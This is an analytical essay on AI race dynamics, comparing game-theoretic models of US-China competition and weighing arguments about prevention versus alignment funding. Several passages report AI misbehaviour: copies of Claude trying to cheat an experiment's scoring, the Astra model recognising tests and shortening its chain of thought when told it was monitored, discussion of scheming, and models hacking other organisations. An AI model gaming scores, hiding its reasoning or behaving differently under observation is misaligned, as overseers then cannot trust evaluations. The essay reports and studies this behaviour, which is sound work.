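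A race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. It is a trust game, or stag hunt, if each side would rather stop when it is sure the other will stop, but would rather race when it expects the other to race. An outcome is stable if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust game mutual stopping is stable too.

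The kind of race affects what a campaign for prevention has to achieve. In a trust game, a treaty could hold if inspectors can show each side that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would want to cheat even if it knew the other was complying, so the treaty would also need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating.

### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later modellers often start from it. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe AI is worth 1 minus the team's enmity towards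 that rival. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in ability. If there are two teams with maximum enmity, and nobody knows how able any team is (including their own), the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk, while keeping it at the maximum and having five teams raises the risk to 80%. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak team wins by skipping precautions.

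Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if two teams with maximum enmity know each other's ability, and from zero to 42% if they have half that enmity. This is because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep their capabilities secret, although secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

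This is a reason to be wary of publishing capability figures, such as the perplexity results that OpenAI decided to release. Inspections don't have to raise the same problem, because an inspector can confirm that a rival has stopped a training run without revealing how good its models are.

In the model, a disaster is never worse for a team than defeat by a hated rival, so the model can't represent a team that fears disaster far more than defeat. Later models can include such teams, and some of them lead to very different conclusions.

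### Whether states want to win or to survive

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated route to AGI. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than half, of getting there first. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) before counting the risk. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a trust game.

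For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, a country gains 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 by accelerating. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, but not if c is 3.

Abraham and colleagues then let both countries collect returns in every period until one of them reaches AGI. Suppose c is 1, so that accelerating is still worth 0.8 after the risk. If each period brings a 10% chance of AGI, mutual care is stable if it earns a country at least 0.09 more per period than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 0.8 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, even if neither country's hopes or fears have changed. Even the lower figure may be hard to reach, because a company that releases models faster usually earns more. If countries can retaliate by accelerating permanently, the requirement is easier to meet while AGI is distant, because mutual care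 then only has to earn more per period than mutual acceleration.

Root, another RAND researcher, is less hopeful about repeated play. In the basic version of his model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play makes matters worse, as does the prospect of decisive weapons or pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds existential risks that build up over time.

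In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust game from the start. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower any rival's military. If so, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. If the system escaped control, it could overpower the state that built it. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy. A state that mainly wants to survive would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it feared that a rival was about to.

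In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table matches their text only if the second player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will. This fits their claim that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

But another of their examples requires much more confidence. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would hold back too. Including the dangers of war and dictatorship would lower the confidence required, but nobody knows by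 how much.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with the RAND paper largely about what states want. A state that wants only security gains nothing by beating a rival that has stopped, but one that also wants the wealth and influence of being first may race anyway.

### The four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the model that is easiest to connect to the indicators. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition.

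Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Losing control of superintelligence is worth −C to both states. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a state considers catastrophe than defeat. A state that considers human extinction and losing to its rival equally bad has a C of 0.

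The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk. The leader's advantage in computing, research and wealth is Δ, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and e ≈ 2.718.

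Each state has two thresholds. Above one it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the other it will pause even if its rival races:

- The leader matches a pause if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.
- The leader pauses against a racing laggard if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.
- The laggard matches a pause if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.
- The laggard pauses against a racing leader if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

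The laggard's formulas differ from the leader's only in using P instead of 1 − P. A state that expects to lose has more to gain from racing, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will hold back.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four worlds. In Preemption, only mutual racing is stable. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

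### Equal rivals

If the two states are equally capable, P is 0.5 and both have the same thresholds. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If its rival pauses, a state will also pause once C exceeds (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. If its rival races, it will still pause once C exceeds (0.85/0.15) × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9.

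The table gives a state's expected payoff at three values of C.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

When C is 1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would gain by pausing together. When C is 3, each state prefers to do the same as its rival, and when C is 10, each prefers to pause whatever its rival does.

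When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust, but the amount of trust required falls as C rises. At a C of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. That threshold drops to 48% at a C of 3 and 13% at a C of 6. So even within the Trust world, persuading leaders that losing control would be worse than they think can lower the standard that inspections need to meet.

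More uncertainty favours a pause. With σ at 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing alone helps less, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but W falls to 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9. Both changes make a mutual pause possible at about the same C, but with the smaller winner's advantage, the pause depends on trust over a much wider range of C. The effect of σ also implies that a pause gets harder to sustain as researchers work out how to build superintelligence and σ falls.

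### A leader and a laggard

A lead changes the problem considerably. Suppose W is still 1, σ is still 0.1, and the leader would win 73% of the time if both raced. The states are then in Preemption when C is below about 2.8, in Trust between 2.8 and 4.3, and in Safe Harmony above 4.3. If the leader would win 88% of the time, the Trust world disappears, and the states are in Preemption below about 1.4, in Subversion between 1.4 and 3.6, and in Safe Harmony above 3.6.

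In Subversion, the laggard would race even if it were sure the leader had paused. It would pause only if it came to fear catastrophe more or to expect less harm from losing. By lengthening the American lead, American chip controls could make it safer for Washington to pause but raise the C that China would need before it joined.

Both sides may also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that states are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about relative capability to favour a pause, which agrees with the earlier result on information. That may not hold if each state assumes the worst. If two equal states each thought they had only a 27% chance of winning, neither would match a pause until C reached 2.8, rather than 1.6.

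### What the indicators measure

| Indicator | Variable it bears on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Δ, through relative computing power; the research share also hints at W | Much of the spending meets ordinary demand |
| National programmes and rhetoric | Leaders' beliefs about W and C | Most statements cost nothing |
| Changes to safety commitments | s, the safety a developer keeps while racing | Practice may be safer than the written policy |
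| Reactions to competitive shocks | Whether a rival matches a pause or an advance | Plans made earlier look like reactions |

Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies a W close to 1. His willingness to sell China older chips suggests a lower W, and it deserves more weight than the slogan because the sales give up some of the American lead.

None of the indicators measures σ, and they measure C poorly, even though C determines which world the states are in once the other variables are known. Heavy spending is consistent with a low C, but also with a high C and a rival that nobody trusts. The clearest evidence of a leader's C would be what he or she gave up to reduce the risk of losing control, especially if that increased the risk of losing the race.

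### Observations that would separate the games

An offer to accept inspections is some evidence of a trust game if the state making it would have to open its own facilities. But a state in a prisoner's dilemma might also want an inspected treaty, since it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. It would insist on penalties as well, because inspections alone wouldn't remove its rival's temptation to cheat. A state would give better evidence of a trust game if it kept holding back after inspectors had confirmed its rival's pause, even though nobody would punish it for resuming.

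Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of governments in a trust game would open their largest data centres to a rival's inspectors without demanding penalties, compared with 5% of those in a prisoner's dilemma. The likelihood ratio is 6, so such an offer should raise the probability of a trust game from 40% to 80%. The US-China dialogue has not publicly produced anything close to such an offer. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would reveal much less about which game the two governments are in.

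A refusal to allow inspections is harder to interpret, because a government that would happily stop racing might still turn inspectors away. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest separating the clusters that train frontier models from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see less of the military. If a government paid to do this before any treaty existed, that would be a fairly costly signal that it wanted one.

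A state's promise to stop if its rival does is weak evidence of what kind of race it is in. A state in a trust game can make the promise sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would make it too, hoping that the rival would stop first. The promise deserves more weight if it specifies what work would stop, what proof of the rival's compliance would be enough, and how the rival could check that the state had stopped too. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so they rely on verification.

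Companies have published something similar. Anthropic's promise to delay if its close competitors are also careful is what we would expect from a player in a trust game. But Anthropic gave up little by publishing it, so we would learn more from how it treats a rival that has verifiably slowed down.

The most direct test of which game is being played is how one side responds when the other holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival keeps racing even after confirming that the other side has stopped, while in a trust game it stops too. In Safe Harmony, a state holds back without waiting for its rival. In Subversion, the leader would match a pause by the laggard, but the laggard would keep racing if the leader paused. An observer who saw only one of these responses could mistake Subversion for a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's pauses were too short and too poorly publicised for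 observers to tell the games apart.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The 15% risk estimate is poorly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues also cite, and on an older survey in which the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. But the surveys covered the risk from AI in general, while the 15% in the model represents the risk that racing adds over a pause, which Roussel and colleagues assume is perfectly safe.

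Changing the figure has an odd effect. The table keeps equal rivals, W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Risk when racing | Mutual pause stable above | Mutual race stable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 2.9 | C = 5.2 |
| 15% | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 30% | C = 0.6 | C = 21.3 |

Contrary to what one would expect, a more dangerous race is more stable here, because s sets both the risk and the speed gained by accepting it, so doubling the risk also doubles B. If the risk doubled to 30% with no extra speed, the thresholds would fall to about 0.3 and 3.1. Evidence that superintelligence is more dangerous than people thought therefore favours a pause, but evidence that skipping precautions saves a lot of time may not.

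The type of race also depends on what happens after a pause. In this model, one side still builds superintelligence safely after a mutual pause, so a state that pauses keeps its chance of winning. A LessWrong essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead assumes that nobody builds it if both sides stop. A state that races alone is then certain to win unless doom occurs. At a 15% risk of doom, mutual stopping is stable only if doom is at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in the first model. If doom is nine times as bad, the essay's model becomes a trust game at a 10% risk. States may therefore need to fear doom considerably more to sustain a ban with no planned end than to sustain a pause that both sides expect to end with a safe system.

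Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only two players, who each choose once. They expect more players to make a pause less likely. They also treat each country as a single actor, although its politicians and companies have their own interests. A commenter on the LessWrong essay observes that superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A company head who believed this might race even if their country would rather stop. States in the model can only race or pause, which leaves out the middle option of pacing. Roussel and colleagues suspect that pacing would be rational only in very specific circumstances, but they have not worked this out.

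States act on the C they perceive rather than the true C. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll that year in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes founded afterwards. Nearly all of this evidence predates 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and rejected a slowdown in 2026, so the trend in Washington may have reversed.

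Public concern has lasted longer. In a Pew survey from February 2026, cited in the LessWrong essay, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But people may think this because they fear for their jobs, and a president may not share their view. None of these polls measures how people weigh losing control of superintelligence against losing the race to a rival, the comparison that determines C. Asking officials in Washington and Beijing to make that comparison, even anonymously, would help more than another poll on whether AI is dangerous.

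## Testing the case that a fiercer race makes prevention urgent

Many people who fear superintelligence think that a fiercer race makes it more urgent to stop. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Racing cuts the time and care that developers give to safety.
2. Alignment is therefore less likely to succeed, or developers are less likely to use its results.
3. The chance to stop shrinks as investment and capability grow.
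4. So prevention should come first, and now.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known call for prevention leaves most of this case unstated. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026, is one sentence long. Its preamble describes experts and public figures who "oppose a rush to superintelligence", but doesn't claim that the chance to stop is shrinking. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes a signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers the statement a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, successful alignment research would help to lift the prohibition, so someone can sign without wanting to fund prevention first.

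Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to accepting the whole argument, because they want a halt before the hardware spreads too widely to monitor.

Rendall and colleagues accept the first two premises. They add that a few careful developers may not be enough, because when many actors can each go ahead alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. But they doubt that restrictions can last, so they think the urgent task is to avoid provoking a race and to share safety research.

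The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has moved towards the conclusion during 2026. In July it published *AI 2040*, a recommended plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers thought people could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. The project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon afterwards, described a temporary pause as a stopgap that governments might skip if catastrophic capabilities were still far enough away.

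By 1 December the project wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that this would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the project wanted American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

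### Time and care

Some developers accept the first premise. In September, Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute.

The clearest evidence that developers have become less careful comes from OpenAI. The company reportedly cut some safety tests from months to days in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that in 2026 it trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The shorter tests are better evidence that racing was to blame, because a company without rivals could also have overlooked the message board.

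If the first premise means that developers devote fewer people or less money to safety as they race harder, recent staffing and spending figures count against it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work. By rough estimates, spending on AI safety across the field more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the race was getting fiercer.

Time is a different matter. If models improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each level of capability. Doubling the staff would keep the total hours the same, but some work can't be hurried, such as finding out how a model behaves over several months of use. Nor can one company easily buy much time by itself. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with its other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. (He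 thinks the true figure is slightly higher.)

The first premise is therefore well supported for time but only weakly for staff and money. This matters for funders because more money can't fully make up for lost time.

### Whether alignment can keep up

The second premise combines two claims, that alignment research is less likely to succeed in a race and that developers are less likely to use it.

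One encouraging result for alignment came from Anthropic in April 2026. The company had nine copies of its Claude model work on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the strong model's extra ability that survived the weak model's supervision. Human researchers reached 23% in a week, and the copies of Claude reached 97% after five more days.

If AI can do alignment research this well, faster progress in AI could help alignment catch up, which would undermine the second premise. But the experiment used a problem that a computer could score automatically, and few important questions in alignment can be scored that way. Some copies also tried to cheat the scoring, and the best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The same kind of AI can also speed up capabilities research.

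Developers would also need to trust the AIs doing the research. The forum post *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* raises the question of how anyone would know that this AI labour was safe and had not sabotaged the work. The main worry is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own.

According to the post, even under very optimistic assumptions, a developer trying to get the existential risk down to 0.25% would need further evidence that was 13 times as likely if the AI was safe as if it was not, which implies a risk of about 3% beforehand. A developer who started out thinking there was a 20% chance that the AI was scheming would need evidence that was about 100 times as likely if it was not scheming as if it was.

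Tests of GPT-6 Astra show why such evidence is hard to get. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the model could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote a much shorter one. A scheming model that behaved well only when it was sure it was being tested would give itself away in the other tests, but a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might not. A shorter log would also leave researchers with less to check.

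These problems could arise without any race, because they come from the models' abilities and training. Astra's release is more relevant to the second premise. OpenAI took the risk seriously enough to slow its work on Astra and strengthen its safeguards before the launch. But according to Rodriguez, it released the model even though the testers had told it that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe.

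Lifland does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Amodei is more optimistic and believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither the Claude experiment nor the Astra tests can settle this disagreement, because both involve systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

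The claim about use is easier to assess. Even in a fierce race, developers will probably adopt a safety technique that has little effect on their models' quality or release dates, but they are less likely to adopt one that makes their models worse or delays them. The AI Futures Project gives the example of safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. Companies might all switch to them if a regulator limited the risk each could take, but a company that switched alone would fall far behind.

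Anthropic has given outsiders one way to test whether a developer in a race can still put safety first. Mathur reports that before Anthropic uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it assesses how the advance would affect safety and monitorability. If Anthropic turned down an advance that its rivals were using, that would be good evidence that a developer can put safety first. If it never turned one down, we would learn less, because every advance might have been safe.

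So the second premise is much stronger for safety work that takes a lot of resources than for work that takes few. A fierce race does not mean that alignment research as a whole is failing.

### Whether the chance to stop is shrinking

Part of the case for the third premise is physical. A halt has to deal with every powerful chip that already exists, and better algorithms let people do more with each one. Investment also adds to the number of people who would lose money if there were a halt.

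The need for advanced chips may leave more time for prevention than campaigners assume, though. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a group that has proposed a pause, notes that only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on AI chips. Going significantly beyond a model like Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The members think a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. But governments would have to phase out the existing chips that can train frontier models, and each year of production adds to the number they would have to phase out.

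Politics doesn't follow such a steady path, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Later treaties limited the weapons without getting rid of them, so in this case the only chance to stop completely came early.

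Accidents did make narrower limits possible. In 1954, fallout from an American test contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which turned many people against testing. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests above ground but continued testing underground. The ozone layer is a more hopeful example. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals responsible, although a large industry already made them. Companies were able to develop substitutes.

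Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a large industry is not an absolute barrier when the damage is visible and people have an alternative. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models if companies stopped building more powerful ones. That alternative is only partial, because AI companies would still lose the profits they expect from better models, and governments would lose whatever military advantage they hope for.

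The incidents of 2026 are the first real test of how governments react to AI accidents. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that their models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed its case, from May, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Support for caution grew afterwards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that on 3 October, more than 60 online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The White House Accord, signed days earlier, was voluntary but stated that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that the American and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation.

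Accidents may still make a difference. At the end of November, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack, while the test ban took nine years. The hacks also did far less visible harm than nuclear fallout, so a worse accident might have a larger effect.

Waiting for an accident to persuade governments would be a terrible plan, because an accident bad enough to persuade them might also be one humanity couldn't recover from. A long period without accidents is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues argue that the absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever, and that apparent success in aligning AGI could make people similarly complacent.

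The third premise seems right about hardware but only half right about politics. Stopping gets technically harder at a fairly steady rate, while political support for it can rise suddenly after an accident and fade if nothing follows.

### Whether prevention should come first

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because high stakes do not mean that an effort will work. A doctor who finds that a disease is deadlier than expected has more reason to want a cure, but no more reason to think that a particular drug works.

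A fiercer race can also raise the value of prevention effort only so far, because in the model described earlier that value is proportional to (1 − a), where a is the chance that alignment succeeds. If racing lowers a from 0.5 to 0.2, prevention effort becomes 60% more valuable, but the increase disappears if the same race makes campaigning 40% less effective. Even if alignment became certain to fail, prevention effort would be worth only twice as much as at the start, while a campaign's effectiveness could fall all the way to zero.

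Supporters of urgency therefore need evidence about what campaigning achieves. The AI Futures Project suggests that an American pause might persuade China that a deal was possible. This is plausible, because the US would show it was serious by giving up research progress. But campaigners would first have to persuade Washington to pause, and Trump has already rejected a slowdown.

The third premise is a better reason to act early than to spend more in total. Suppose a funder plans to support both strategies over the next five years. If a halt gets harder each year while AI assistants make alignment research cheaper, it makes sense to spend more of the prevention money at the start and more of the alignment money later. Alignment groups should still be kept open in the meantime, because good researchers take years to train and some questions need answers before powerful systems arrive.

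Some of the prevention money should go to preparing for a chance to pass legislation. Legislators may be willing to act for only a few weeks after a serious accident, and a group that already has a draft bill and knows their staff can use that time much more easily than one starting from nothing. Acting now is therefore easier to justify than putting prevention first. Early preparation is worth funding if there is a reasonable chance that an opportunity will come, but giving prevention most of a budget requires confidence that campaigning works better than alignment research.

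### How developers would come to use alignment research

A fierce race also lowers the return on alignment research if it stops developers from using safety work. Opponents of the urgency argument who would give up on prevention and fund alignment instead therefore have to explain why the winner of the race would use that research.

Amodei calls his explanation the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract employees they also want. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its "top" is still woefully inadequate. The Race to the Top seems most likely to spread practices that require little time or money or that appeal to recruits, and less likely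 to spread a technique that would delay a company by several months.

Sharing research directly is another route, and it can work even between enemies. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think states could share alignment research in the same way, because none wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But the Soviet Union could use permissive action links without giving up any missiles, and a state would find it much harder to accept an alignment technique that slowed it down.

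Companies could also agree on common standards. Under the Accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set them. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the Accord's most important provision if it protects the signatories from antitrust law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

The remaining option is to require companies to do safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring each company to spend at least a set share of its computing on safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and to publish the results. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the results, so they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this computing to improve its models would supply all the computing but share the benefits with its rivals.

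This rule would produce research without making anyone use it. The project also proposes a limit on the risk each company may take, which would give companies a reason to adopt expensive techniques. The limit would depend on outside assessors who could measure the risk and resist pressure from the companies.

Either rule needs political support, so the alignment strategy can face some of the same obstacles as prevention. The obstacles are smaller, because legislators would be asking companies to be more careful rather than to stop. But a funder who thinks governments will never restrain AI companies can't rely on governments to make those companies use alignment research either.

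The difference can be large. Suppose a project would raise a by 0.02 if the leading developer used the result. If the technique adds no delay or expense and there is an 80% chance that the developer will use it, the expected gain is 0.016. If it would delay a model by two months and the chance is only 20%, the expected gain falls to 0.004. A law that brought the chance back up to 80% would raise the expected gain as much as quadrupling the project's effect would. Alignment funders should therefore ask applicants which developers would have to use their work, what those developers would sacrifice by using it, and why they would accept that sacrifice with a rival close behind.

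## Testing the case that a fiercer race puts prevention out of reach

Someone can fear superintelligence and still think campaigning to stop it is a waste of money. On this view, nobody will leave a race with such high stakes, and a country that stops alone only changes who wins.

### The argument at full strength

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The last two concern whether a halt is desirable. Only the first bears on feasibility, because he assumes that authoritarian states would keep developing AI.

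Aschenbrenner defended that assumption in 2024. He argued that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also see that a few months' delay could leave the government permanently behind. He therefore considered a safety treaty fanciful, since each side would be tempted to break it and would expect the other to break it too.

The economist Noah Smith is even more pessimistic. On his blog, Noahpinion, he doubts that people can do much about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He thinks halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could bring one about. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban "merely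 assures that someone else will get them first".

If Smith is right, neither prevention nor alignment is worth much, because he also expects an intelligence explosion to outpace alignment research immediately. His argument therefore gives little support to people who want to move money from prevention to alignment.

"Out of reach" can mean that restraint would give China the lead, that nobody could verify an agreement, that the political will is missing, or that competition always defeats restraint. These claims need different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

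### Restraint hands the lead to China

An estimate published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 challenges the common assumption that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about seven months behind American ones, but that much of their progress came from following the Americans. Without that help, by its estimate, they would be about 13 to 14 months behind.

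ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Followers can also copy proven techniques or wait for expensive training data to get cheaper.

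#### Where the numbers come from

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The longer estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with more computing power, IFP expected this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months.

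A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or half of the 13 months, so IFP's figures are consistent.

These figures are not independent, though. The 6.5 months is half of the 13 months that IFP expected from computing alone, so adding it to Epoch's seven to get about 13.5 does not independently confirm IFP's figure. Saif Khan, who estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, has also written for IFP, so his estimate may not be a separate check either.

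The current gap is better supported. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that the gap might grow to nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and American models. These figures count from public release, and ChinaTalk would add about two months because American developers often keep their best models internal for longer.

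#### What could make the estimate wrong

The gap between the United States and China may be smaller than average where it matters most. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", meaning that it helps some abilities much more than others. ChinaTalk thinks China has gained most from following the United States, and come closest to it, in software written by AI agents. That is also the ability most useful for automating AI research.

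China could also pool its chips in a national project. The 16-fold figure compares companies, and the gap between the countries is smaller. Just Security cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States at 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China at 14%, a ratio of about five. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google alone had about 15%, so a Chinese project with every advanced chip in the country would have roughly matched Google. If both countries pooled their chips, the American advantage would amount to about eight months by IFP's reasoning.

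Washington has some control over this, because American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours.

The estimate will soon be tested. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from it by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. If the defences hold and the gap still stays near seven months, distillation probably mattered less than IFP thought.

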